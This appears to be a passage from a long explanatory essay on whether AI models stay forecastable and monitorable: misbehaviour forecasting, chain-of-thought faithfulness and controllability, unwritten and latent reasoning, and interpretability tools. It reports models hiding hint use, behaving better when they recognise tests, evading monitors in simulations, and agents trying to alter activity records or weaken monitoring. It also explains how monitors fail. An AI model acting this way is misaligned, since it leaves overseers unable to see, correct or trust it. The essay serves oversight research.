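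The lazy forecast did well mainly because GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor. Simulation beat it in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Among the large changes for which the researchers could compare simulation with the difficult prompts, simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases out of 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

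One forecast was far too low. Some models had learned to use the web browser as a calculator while acting as though they had searched for something. The researchers expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but it happened in 35.2. They attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, and calculate that without these their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is plausible, but the next model will be a better test, because they worked this out afterwards and had also changed their method once after GPT-5.4's release, before finalizing the forecasts.

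Agents are harder to simulate because developers don't want an unreleased model to act on live systems. The researchers had a second language model make up the replies from the agent's tools. It could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a store of past replies from the same tools. A judge asked to pick the real record from a pair was right only about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks this way and forecast that GPT-6 Astra would produce about half as many serious problems as GPT-5.6 Sol.

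This is the best evidence that people can forecast a model's conduct, and it comes from successive models of increasing capability. Greater capability could still make forecasting harder, because the method depends on people asking the new model for the same sorts of things as the old one. If the new model can suddenly run a laboratory or manage a company's accounts, people will start giving it such work, and conversations with the old model will contain no examples. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't cover such a sudden change.

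### Forecasts that could settle the dispute

Developers could settle much of this question by publishing forecasts before each release and letting outsiders score them. They would forecast the same measures for several generations of models, namely average error, task scores, success on particular questions and rates of misbehaviour. They would also need to forecast across the same gap each time, for example by predicting from models with a hundredth of the computing power. Otherwise, a developer could look better at forecasting just by releasing models that differ less from one another.

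For the same reason, the score has to include a comparison with the lazy forecast:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the lazy forecast)

Suppose a developer's forecasts are wrong by a factor of two for each of two successive models. The lazy forecast is also wrong by a factor of two for the first model, but by a factor of eight for the second, whose behaviour changes more. If we count errors in doublings, the developer's skill is 1 − 1/1, or zero, for the first model and 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, for the second. The developer's two forecasts were equally inaccurate, but the second was much more useful. If skill across the same distance fell steadily as capability rose, that would be strong evidence for Pachocki's view. If it held steady while models became much more capable, that would count against it, at least for the things on the list.

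Outsiders can start forecasting misbehaviour without a developer's private records. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough to separate common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones. But to score such forecasts, outsiders need the rates of misbehaviour in production, which only the developer has. They would also have to check the graders, because some rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception.

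Very rare failures will remain hard to forecast for longer, since a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling, which works only if someone can guess which conversations those are.

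## Whether more capable systems show less of their reasoning

Some of OpenAI's graders for counting misbehaviour look for deception in a model's chain of thought. If models write down less of their reasoning as they improve, these graders will miss more deception, and people will lose one of the few accounts of a model's behaviour that they can read. Until mid-2026, the evidence was fairly reassuring. But by early December, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI had all reported that recent models were harder to monitor than earlier ones, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

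### Why hard problems need written steps

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, networks that pass each word piece through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use the output of the layers below it, but it can't send anything back down. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each performs one step of a calculation. The model can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but it can do at most 100 steps in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Then it has to produce a word piece, which goes back in at the bottom of the stack. If the model writes 1,000 word pieces before it answers, it can perform up to 100,000 steps in sequence.

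*Chain of Thought Monitorability* compares a model's written reasoning to working memory. Any long enough sequence of reasoning has to pass through it, and people can usually follow it because the model learned to use words from human writing. The paper distinguishes this need to write out reasoning from a tendency to do so. A model may write out steps even when it could manage without them, and an overseer can learn a lot from those steps, but this tendency is easier to lose than the need.

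Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, a monitor may miss a harmful plan because the text may contain only the harmless part, while the incriminating part stays inside the network. Some harmful acts also need very little reasoning. According to the paper, the worst ones probably need more, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company. But an agent with full access to a hospital's records could delete them with one command.

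How much a model needs to write also depends on its skill. A pupil who adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time performs 99 additions, but one who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result in her head. A better model may know shorter routes to an answer, so it can solve a problem without the written steps that an older model with just as many layers needed.

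### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that produced the answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by giving two models hints on test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up arguments for the wrong answer and didn't mention using the hints.

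That is strong evidence against treating the text as a complete record. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in July 2026 that the hint test is a poor measure of faithfulness as a whole, since a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. Suppose a hint points to answer B, and the model finds weak reasons to reject A, C and D. Its written steps lead to B without mentioning the hint. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

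The better measure depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to predict the answer can do so from the biased steps. A regulator who wants to know whether an applicant's birthplace influenced a loan decision needs the text to mention birthplace, so the hint test is more relevant to her.

The test is also a poor guide to longer tasks. Using a hint requires almost no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that most tests of faithfulness use simple questions and can't distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. A model could leave out three of every four hints it uses and still have to write out its plan for a month-long project.

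A monitor can perform worse when it reads a model's reasoning. In a simulated security exercise, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in the records of GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the other model's actions, but 51%, Exame reports, when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain the difference. A plausible excuse in the reasoning may have misled the monitor, and two models from the same family may overlook the same things. AISI could not easily check the second possibility because OpenAI had asked it, for the time being, to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

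This conflicts with OpenAI's 2025 finding that reading the chain of thought helped in almost every setting. The conflicting result comes from one comparison of unknown size, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding. As a precaution, an overseer can run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and investigate anything either version flags. On the same records, that would miss at most 19%, though it would also raise more false alarms.

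### Longer reasoning and what it costs

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, was the most thorough study of the trend up to then, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It found that the longer a model reasoned before it acted, the more an observer could tell from its written reasoning. Since developers were then improving their models largely by having them reason for longer, greater capability and better monitoring seemed to go together.

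Over the course of two large OpenAI training runs, the chain of thought became shorter and monitorability fell on some tasks, though the average over all the tests didn't show this. One of these tasks was a set of science questions whose prompts gave the answer away. The models could do these tasks with less reasoning, so the result is what one would expect if training removes text that a model doesn't need.

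OpenAI also found that a developer can sometimes choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that gets equally good results by reasoning at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing, as the Russian business magazine Инк notes in its account of the research. Suppose the large model uses five units of computing per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while the small one uses one unit per token and writes 10,000. The small model's answer then takes 10,000 units instead of 5,000. A bank might gladly pay for the extra computing when an agent moves customers' money. A company that answers millions of casual questions a day has much less reason to, and its customers would also have to wait longer.

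The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warned in January that technical and commercial pressure could stop chains of thought from revealing a model's reasoning. It also said that training the reasoning directly might be right even if it made monitoring worse, because it might improve safety in other ways. So far the commercial pressure looks like the more immediate threat, since every developer wants answers that cost less.

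### Control over the text

An overseer would worry less about a model's reasoning if the model could not control what it contained. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at three universities published a measure of this control, called chain-of-thought controllability. They gave a model a problem along with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid a word, adopt a style or insert a phrase. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its chain of thought. Its score was the share of its chains of thought that followed the instruction.

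In both accounts of the study, most models had very little control. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives scores from 0.1% to about 15.4% for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The Decoder gives the same lowest score but a highest of 36.1%, and counts more than 14,000 tasks, so the two may describe different versions of the results. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.2%, although it was one of the stronger reasoners. The study also found that controllability fell with more reinforcement learning, which suggested that ordinary progress would keep it low.

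That expectation lasted about six months. For chains of 750 to 1,250 word pieces, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to the report on Astra's system card in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The March finding also seems to conflict with the one OpenAI reported in November, that reinforcement learning and model-written data can increase this control, but reinforcement learning need not always push in the same direction. It strengthens whatever kinds of reasoning tend to come before high-scoring answers. In a very simple model, each round of training multiplies the odds that a chain obeys by a factor *g*. Suppose a model starts at 1.7%, as GPT-5.5 Thinking did, and goes through 30 rounds:

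| Factor *g* per round | Share of chains that obey after 30 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07% |
| 1.0 | 1.7% |
| 1.1 | 23% |

The values of *g* are invented, but they show how a small change in what training happens to favour can reverse the trend. If attention to such instructions interferes with solving the problem, *g* is below 1 and control weakens. If newer training tasks reward a model for keeping track of what it may and may not write, *g* is above 1. Model-written data could also raise the starting point, because it may contain examples of reasoning that follows instructions.

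Another explanation is that stronger models have less need to write out their reasoning. A person who can do long division in her head doesn't need paper for the steps, so she can write whatever she likes on it. Similarly, a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps can follow an odd instruction about its chain of thought with little loss of performance. Both explanations are plausible and both could be true, but no direct experiment has established how much of Astra's jump either one accounts for.

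Control is much harder to keep up over a long chain. If Astra's chance of obeying for about 1,000 word pieces is 0.609, and its chance is the same and independent for each further 1,000, it will obey throughout a chain of 10,000 with probability

0.609^10 ≈ 0.007

which is less than one time in 100. Failures are probably not independent, since a model that has understood an instruction may go on following it, so the true figure could be considerably higher. But the general pattern matches what AISI found. When it told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent ones did so better than earlier ones, but they still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. A plan that takes that much writing should therefore remain fairly hard to hide for now.

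The 60.9% figure reflects models following instructions, which developers usually want, and should not be read as a measure of deceit. AISI limits its finding to tests with explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the report has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. According to Инк, OpenAI found that in some of its trials, models with more control over their text were no more successful at evading monitors. An overseer can use controllability to judge what a model could do if it had a reason to, but not whether it has one.

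Still, models can react to being monitored even without being told to hide anything. When OpenAI told Astra that its chain of thought was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote far less, Financial Express reports. In one test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Recent models also get past automated monitors in simulated tests more often than earlier ones did, according to 凤凰网科技 and OpenAI's latest system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

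### Reasoning that nobody can read

AISI measured unwritten reasoning by having models answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition mathematics student would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before solved problems that would take the student about six minutes.

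This nearly sevenfold increase matters for the argument from need. Overseers who assumed that a model must write down anything that takes a person more than ten minutes would have been right about the older models and wrong about Astra. But the minutes are estimates of difficulty for a person, and they can't be converted into the number of steps the model performed. Competition problems often have a short solution that is hard to find, like the formula for adding up the numbers from 1 to 100. Breaking into a company or sabotaging a research project requires discovering facts along the way, and may have no short solution. Astra's ability to silently solve math problems that take a person 40 minutes is therefore weak evidence that it could silently plan sabotage that would take a person 40 minutes to plan.

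The likeliest cause is simply better prediction of text. OpenAI found in November that models do more without writing when their perplexity is lower. Perplexity restates the average error on text, *L*, as e^*L*, and 1/e^*L* is the typical probability of the correct next word piece. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports some values of *L* that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models. If these use natural logarithms, they translate as follows:

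| Model or stage | *L* on OpenAI's main test set | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began to answer open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The next range Pachocki expects | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Developers can't easily give up this source of unwritten reasoning, because lowering *L* is the main purpose of the first stage of training. Even if they stopped grading the chain of thought and removed every instruction about it from the training data, a better predictor would still need less written reasoning. The growth of unwritten reasoning therefore seems more lasting than the growth of controllability, which a different mix of training might reverse.

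For agents, the loss is smaller than the mathematics result suggests. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful attacks in simulated tests contained no chain of thought, only commands to software tools. The model reads the result of each command before giving the next, so the commands and results serve as working memory, much as written reasoning does. An investigator can still read what the agent did and in what order, but has to work out why.

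The reasoning behind the most worrying behaviour at OpenAI has also remained readable so far. The company's agents sometimes tried to alter records of their own activity or weaken the monitoring of its internal work. According to 凤凰网科技, their reasoning was transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it. This is good news about the known cases, but nobody can tell from them how many others there were, because a monitor that depends on readable reasoning mostly finds agents whose reasoning is readable.

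### Latent reasoning

A Transformer could also perform more steps in sequence than it has layers by feeding its internal numbers, rather than a word piece, back into the first layer. Researchers call this latent reasoning. A model with 100 layers that made 50 passes this way could perform 5,000 operations in sequence without writing any text for an overseer to read.

Latent reasoning appeals to developers because a model's internal state can hold far more information than a word piece. A word piece from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits, while an internal state of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold 160,000. A model that reasons in text has to reduce the result of each step to a word piece before it can continue, so latent reasoning might need fewer steps. The gain could be much smaller than the difference in capacity, because a model may have no use for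 most of the extra room.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites research models that reason in numbers and warns that they might not need to write down any of their reasoning. It recommends that developers who build models this way document the decision when they release them. It also suggests hybrid designs, in which a model reasons partly in numbers but still writes some of its reasoning down.

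It is harder to establish whether any leading developer has released such a model. After GPT-6 Astra came out, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new method that improved the model and may have made its reasoning less transparent. According to TVN24's *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować*, OpenAI denies that Astra reasons in a layer hidden from its overseers, but acknowledges that the model writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did. OpenAI says it did not intend that change.

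OpenAI also reported in November that some architectural changes increase how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. This does not confirm The Information's story, because a network can gain more sequential steps just by having more layers. Astra's ability to do mathematics without writing out the steps doesn't confirm it either, because lower perplexity could also explain that ability. Outsiders can't check, since OpenAI keeps Astra's design secret. Latent reasoning exists in published research, but its use in Astra remains an allegation, which OpenAI denies.

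The experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* in May 2026 disagreed about whether latent reasoning would take over. Taylor and colleagues expect monitoring that relies on a model's need to write out its reasoning to get worse either way. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale considers the limited view into models' reasoning more serious than the attack on Hugging Face. Her comparison seems premature, since the attack did real damage and the loss of readable reasoning is still partial. But companies can repair the systems that the agents broke into, and it is much less clear how to make a model write down steps it no longer needs to write.

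### How much monitoring has been lost

In May, Jordan Taylor said that, in his personal view, oversight was "pretty decent" because people could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad. He added that oversight might be easy then compared with what was coming. In December, he and his colleagues at AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

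AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. thezvi goes further and expects that monitoring OpenAI's chains of thought will soon have little value where it matters most. He grants that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they had access to both the reasoning and the actions. AISI's judgement fits the evidence better, because controllability still seems to break down over long chains and the mathematics result concerns problems that take a student less than an hour.

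OpenAI calls controllability and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but thinks that together they suggest models are becoming harder to monitor. A model that scores high on both might still write honest, detailed reasoning by default, and one that scores low on both might carry out a harmful act that needed no reasoning.

Counting the misbehaviour that monitors find in real or simulated work is more direct, but the count can fall either because a model misbehaves less or because monitors miss more. Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks. If monitors went from noticing 80% of misbehaviour to noticing 40%, alarms would halve even if the model behaved exactly as before. Weaker monitoring probably doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement, because monitors can see actions as well as reasoning. Axios'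 *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) concludes that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. These two claims are not independent, because a low number of alarms is weaker evidence of safety when a model is harder to monitor.

To separate the two, a tester has to know how often the model misbehaved without relying on the monitor. The tester could set tasks in which any violation leaves a trace that a program can check, such as a changed file, and then measure the share of violations the monitor caught. That share depends on both the monitor and the model. A fair comparison of several generations of models would use the same monitor and the same rate of false alarms for all of them, then repeat the test with the best monitor available at the time of each generation. If the fixed monitor caught a steadily smaller share while the best one kept up, models would be showing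 less, but overseers would be compensating.

Testers would also have to find out which tasks models still can't do without writing out their reasoning. They can give a model a dangerous task in simulation with its chain of thought switched off. If it fails without the text and succeeds with it, the text helps it do the task. They can also alter a step in the reasoning and see whether the model's next action changes, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests. Suppose testers switched off the chain of thought for 100 dangerous tasks, and one generation of models could still do five of them, the next 20 and the one after that 60. The case for relying on written reasoning would then be very weak, even if the models still usually wrote it. If the number stayed near five while the models grew much more capable at everything else, that would be strong evidence that models need written reasoning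 for most of these tasks.

Outsiders lack information about latent reasoning that developers already have. Redwood Research proposes that companies publish reports on how many sequential steps their models can perform out of sight, and that independent evaluators check these reports. The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, so that outsiders would learn about a design change before it reached a product. The evaluators would not have to see the designs. Redwood Research thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to tell the evaluators if a report is false.

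Pachocki has proposed that developers go beyond disclosure and agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until they reached a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to monitors that read chains of thought. Perplexity is a sensible basis for a limit if it drives unwritten reasoning, and a developer can measure it early in training. But companies would have to measure it in the same way on the same text, or a developer could stay within the limit by choosing a harder test set. The proposal also depends on someone building that successor. The main candidates Financial Express mentions include monitors that read a network's internal activity, which would not depend on the model writing anything down.

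## Whether examining a network's internals can explain larger models

If a model no longer writes down its reasoning, an overseer can try to read that reasoning from the network. Every layer of a Transformer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word piece. A developer can record all of them, but it is harder to work out what they represent and how the network uses them. An explanation can fit every recorded number and still be wrong about causes, so researchers test it by changing some activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

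### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether activations carry one particular piece of information, such as whether an answer is deceptive. A researcher collects honest and deceptive answers from a model and records the activations at one layer, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. She then fits a weight to each activation so that the sum

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. If the same weights also sort new answers correctly, the activations contain something that distinguishes the two.

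In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect deceptive answers from models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The probes did no better than guessing on the smallest models, but were right 70% to 80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion weights and more than 90% of the time on versions trained to reason. Over this range, deception was easier to detect in larger models. But when deception is rare, even a probe with 90% accuracy produces mostly false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 answers are deceptive and the probe classifies 90% of each kind correctly, it will flag nine deceptive answers and 999 honest ones.

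A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. For example, a probe for deception might have picked up a tone that often accompanies deception. To check, a researcher can add or subtract the pattern of activations that the probe found and see whether the model behaves differently.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model no longer misbehaved at all in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, and the researchers suspected that it recognised the tests. They compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern for "this is a test", and subtracted that pattern while the model worked. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. This is good evidence that recognising the tests had improved its behaviour,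 though subtracting a pattern can have side effects that look like the expected result.

Probes need little enough computing power for everyday use, and Google has added them to its public Gemini service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their main weakness is that each detects only what somebody thought to look for.

### Sparse dictionaries

Researchers use sparse dictionaries to try to list what a network represents without deciding in advance what to look for. They can't just list what each neuron responds to, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

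To build a dictionary, researchers train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations *h* as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each *a* is that feature's current strength. Training penalises the second network for inaccurate sums and for using many features at once. Someone then reads the passages in which a feature was strongest and labels the feature. Language models can now do this cheaply. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

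A feature's label is successful if the feature is active when the concept is relevant and changing the feature has the effect the label suggests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and examined which were active as the model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. This is strong evidence that the model had selected its rhyme in advance. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

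A dictionary never reproduces the activations exactly. The DeepMind team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, writes that this error "shows no signs of going away" and that nobody knows how much error is tolerable in an explanation. The team had expected probes built from dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still considers dictionaries good for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that mark whether a model can recall any facts about a person.

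### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing connects the features into an account of how the model reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues did it in five steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model in which dictionary features stand in for many of its neurons.
2. Run a prompt through it and record whatever the features fail to capture as an unexplained remainder.
3. Calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the others and the final answer.
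4. Drop the connections that made little difference, and group features with related meanings.
5. Change those groups in the *original* model and see whether the effects match.

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have memorised or worked out. A trace of the model's internal activity showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut that skipped the "Texas" features. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

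This explanation passes the test, because it correctly predicted the answer to a question that nobody had asked. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their traces for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even the successful traces captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, so it can't explain an answer that depends mainly on that. These limits are a bigger problem for accident investigators than for scientists, because investigators have to explain the prompt that caused the accident and can't choose one that the method handles well.

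### Explanation and size

Early attempts to explain larger models were discouraging. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The method worked poorly on larger models. OpenAI thought this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

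OpenAI had some reason for optimism because more capable models wrote better explanations. If that continued, the tools would improve along with the models they had to explain. But the scores measured only how well an explanation matched a neuron's recorded activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations by intervention and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

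Zimmermann and colleagues studied how well people could make sense of nine image-recognition models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that larger models and models trained on more data were no easier to interpret, and that the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

If superposition is real, studying single neurons was a poor approach, so these results may reflect the methods more than the large models. Later work suggests that a model's design can matter more than its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares six language models, some of which use grouped-query attention. Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that move information from one word to another, and in this design several heads share part of their calculations. In the models with this design, behaviours depended on one or two heads, and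 switching those off removed the behaviour cleanly, whereas in models of similar size without it, the same behaviours were spread over many heads and were hard to remove.

Six models are too few to settle the question, but they cast doubt on the idea that every increase in size makes a network harder to explain. Engineers introduced grouped-query attention to make models run more efficiently, and its effect on interpretability was unintended, so the next efficient design could just as easily make models harder to interpret.

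Larger models take more computation to examine. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the computation needed to find circuits by intervention rises with the size of the model. For example, a researcher might switch off each component in turn and rerun the model. If a larger model has ten times as many components and each run takes ten times as much computation, the search takes 100 times as much. The paper proposes a statistical method that avoids most of these runs.

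### Reading words that a model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence from much more capable models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change in the activations at one layer would change those at the final layer, now or later in the text. It averages this over 1,000 prompts:

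J = average of (change at the final layer ÷ small change at this layer)

Since the activations are long lists, *J* is a large table of such ratios. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*, and converting the result to words as the model does at its final layer, gives a ranked list of words those activations tend to make the model say. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general tendency to mention a concept from effects specific to one text.

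For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

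Haiku is the smallest of the three models, so the explanations at least did not get worse as the models got larger. But the researchers used questions for which the lens had already shown the middle step, so the 70% is not a share of ordinary prompts and doesn't show that the method is nearly three times as good as the circuit tracing of 2025. The models also differ in their training, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open how their results depend on size.

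The study also shows why accurate probes can mislead. The researchers made a probe for the unspoken middle step of each question and split it into two parts. The part that the lens could read made up 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the larger remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the readable part. Most of what the probe had picked up was related to the concept but had little influence on the answer.

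The lens misses some of what a model does. In another experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model while it read a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, evidently relying on information about the language that the swap hadn't changed.

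This limits what the lens can do for safety. It did reveal words such as "reward" and "bias" in a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. But it could miss misbehaviour so well practised that a model carries it out as automatically as it continued the Spanish text. It could also miss a plan whose central idea has no one-word name, because it reads only single words. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens a useful addition to other methods but do not claim that it would reveal every sophisticated plan. All the models they studied are older than GPT-6 Astra, so their results do not show how much of Astra's unwritten reasoning the lens would recover.

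### Building networks that people can read

Developers could instead train models to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

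They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform a simple task. They froze everything else at its average value and checked that the model could still do the task, then removed only that part and checked that it couldn't. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same average error. One model needed only nine connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that record to the end.

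Another circuit counted how deeply one list sat inside another, so that the model would close it with the right number of brackets. The circuit averaged a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when opening brackets make up more than 15% of the text so far (an invented figure). Two opening brackets in 10 word pieces make 20%, so the model gets the answer right, but the same two in 20 word pieces make only 10%, so it gets the answer wrong. The researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Few explanations of any network have passed such a demanding test. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

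Gao and colleagues call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. For a given total size, setting more of the weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Making the model larger without adding non-zero weights improved both interpretability and capability, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A model with 70 billion weights has at least several hundred times as many. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand also took about a day of a researcher's time.

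Researchers have begun using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their layers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of a sparse model's non-zero weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

A less drastic approach may reduce performance much less. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 8 billion weights with an added module meant to tie their internal representations to concepts that people understand. The module changed the exponent of the scaling law by a small, fixed amount across a thousandfold range of training computation.

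However, a fixed difference in the exponent means that the percentage of extra computing a readable model needs grows with scale. Suppose the reducible part of a normal model's error falls in proportion to *C*^−0.050, where *C* is the computing used, and the readable model's falls in proportion to *C*^−0.049. To match the improvement that a normal model gets from 1,000 times as much computing, the readable one needs about 1,150 times as much, and to match the improvement from a million times as much, it needs about 1.33 million times. These exponents are invented, and using 15% or 33% more computing might be well worth it. But a model with readable concepts may still combine them in ways that nobody can follow, so the result doesn't show that developers could get the clarity of the nine-connection circuit with that much extra computing.

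### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

Some people expect superhuman systems to rely on ideas that humans couldn't grasp even if researchers found them. Yampolskiy's comparison of adults with five-year-olds suggests the same. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this idea in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in *PNAS*) using AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games and became stronger than any person.

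Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for simple patterns that accounted for the plans it chose. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and only if a second AI system that lacked the pattern could learn it and play better in related positions. They then turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fighting was, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side.

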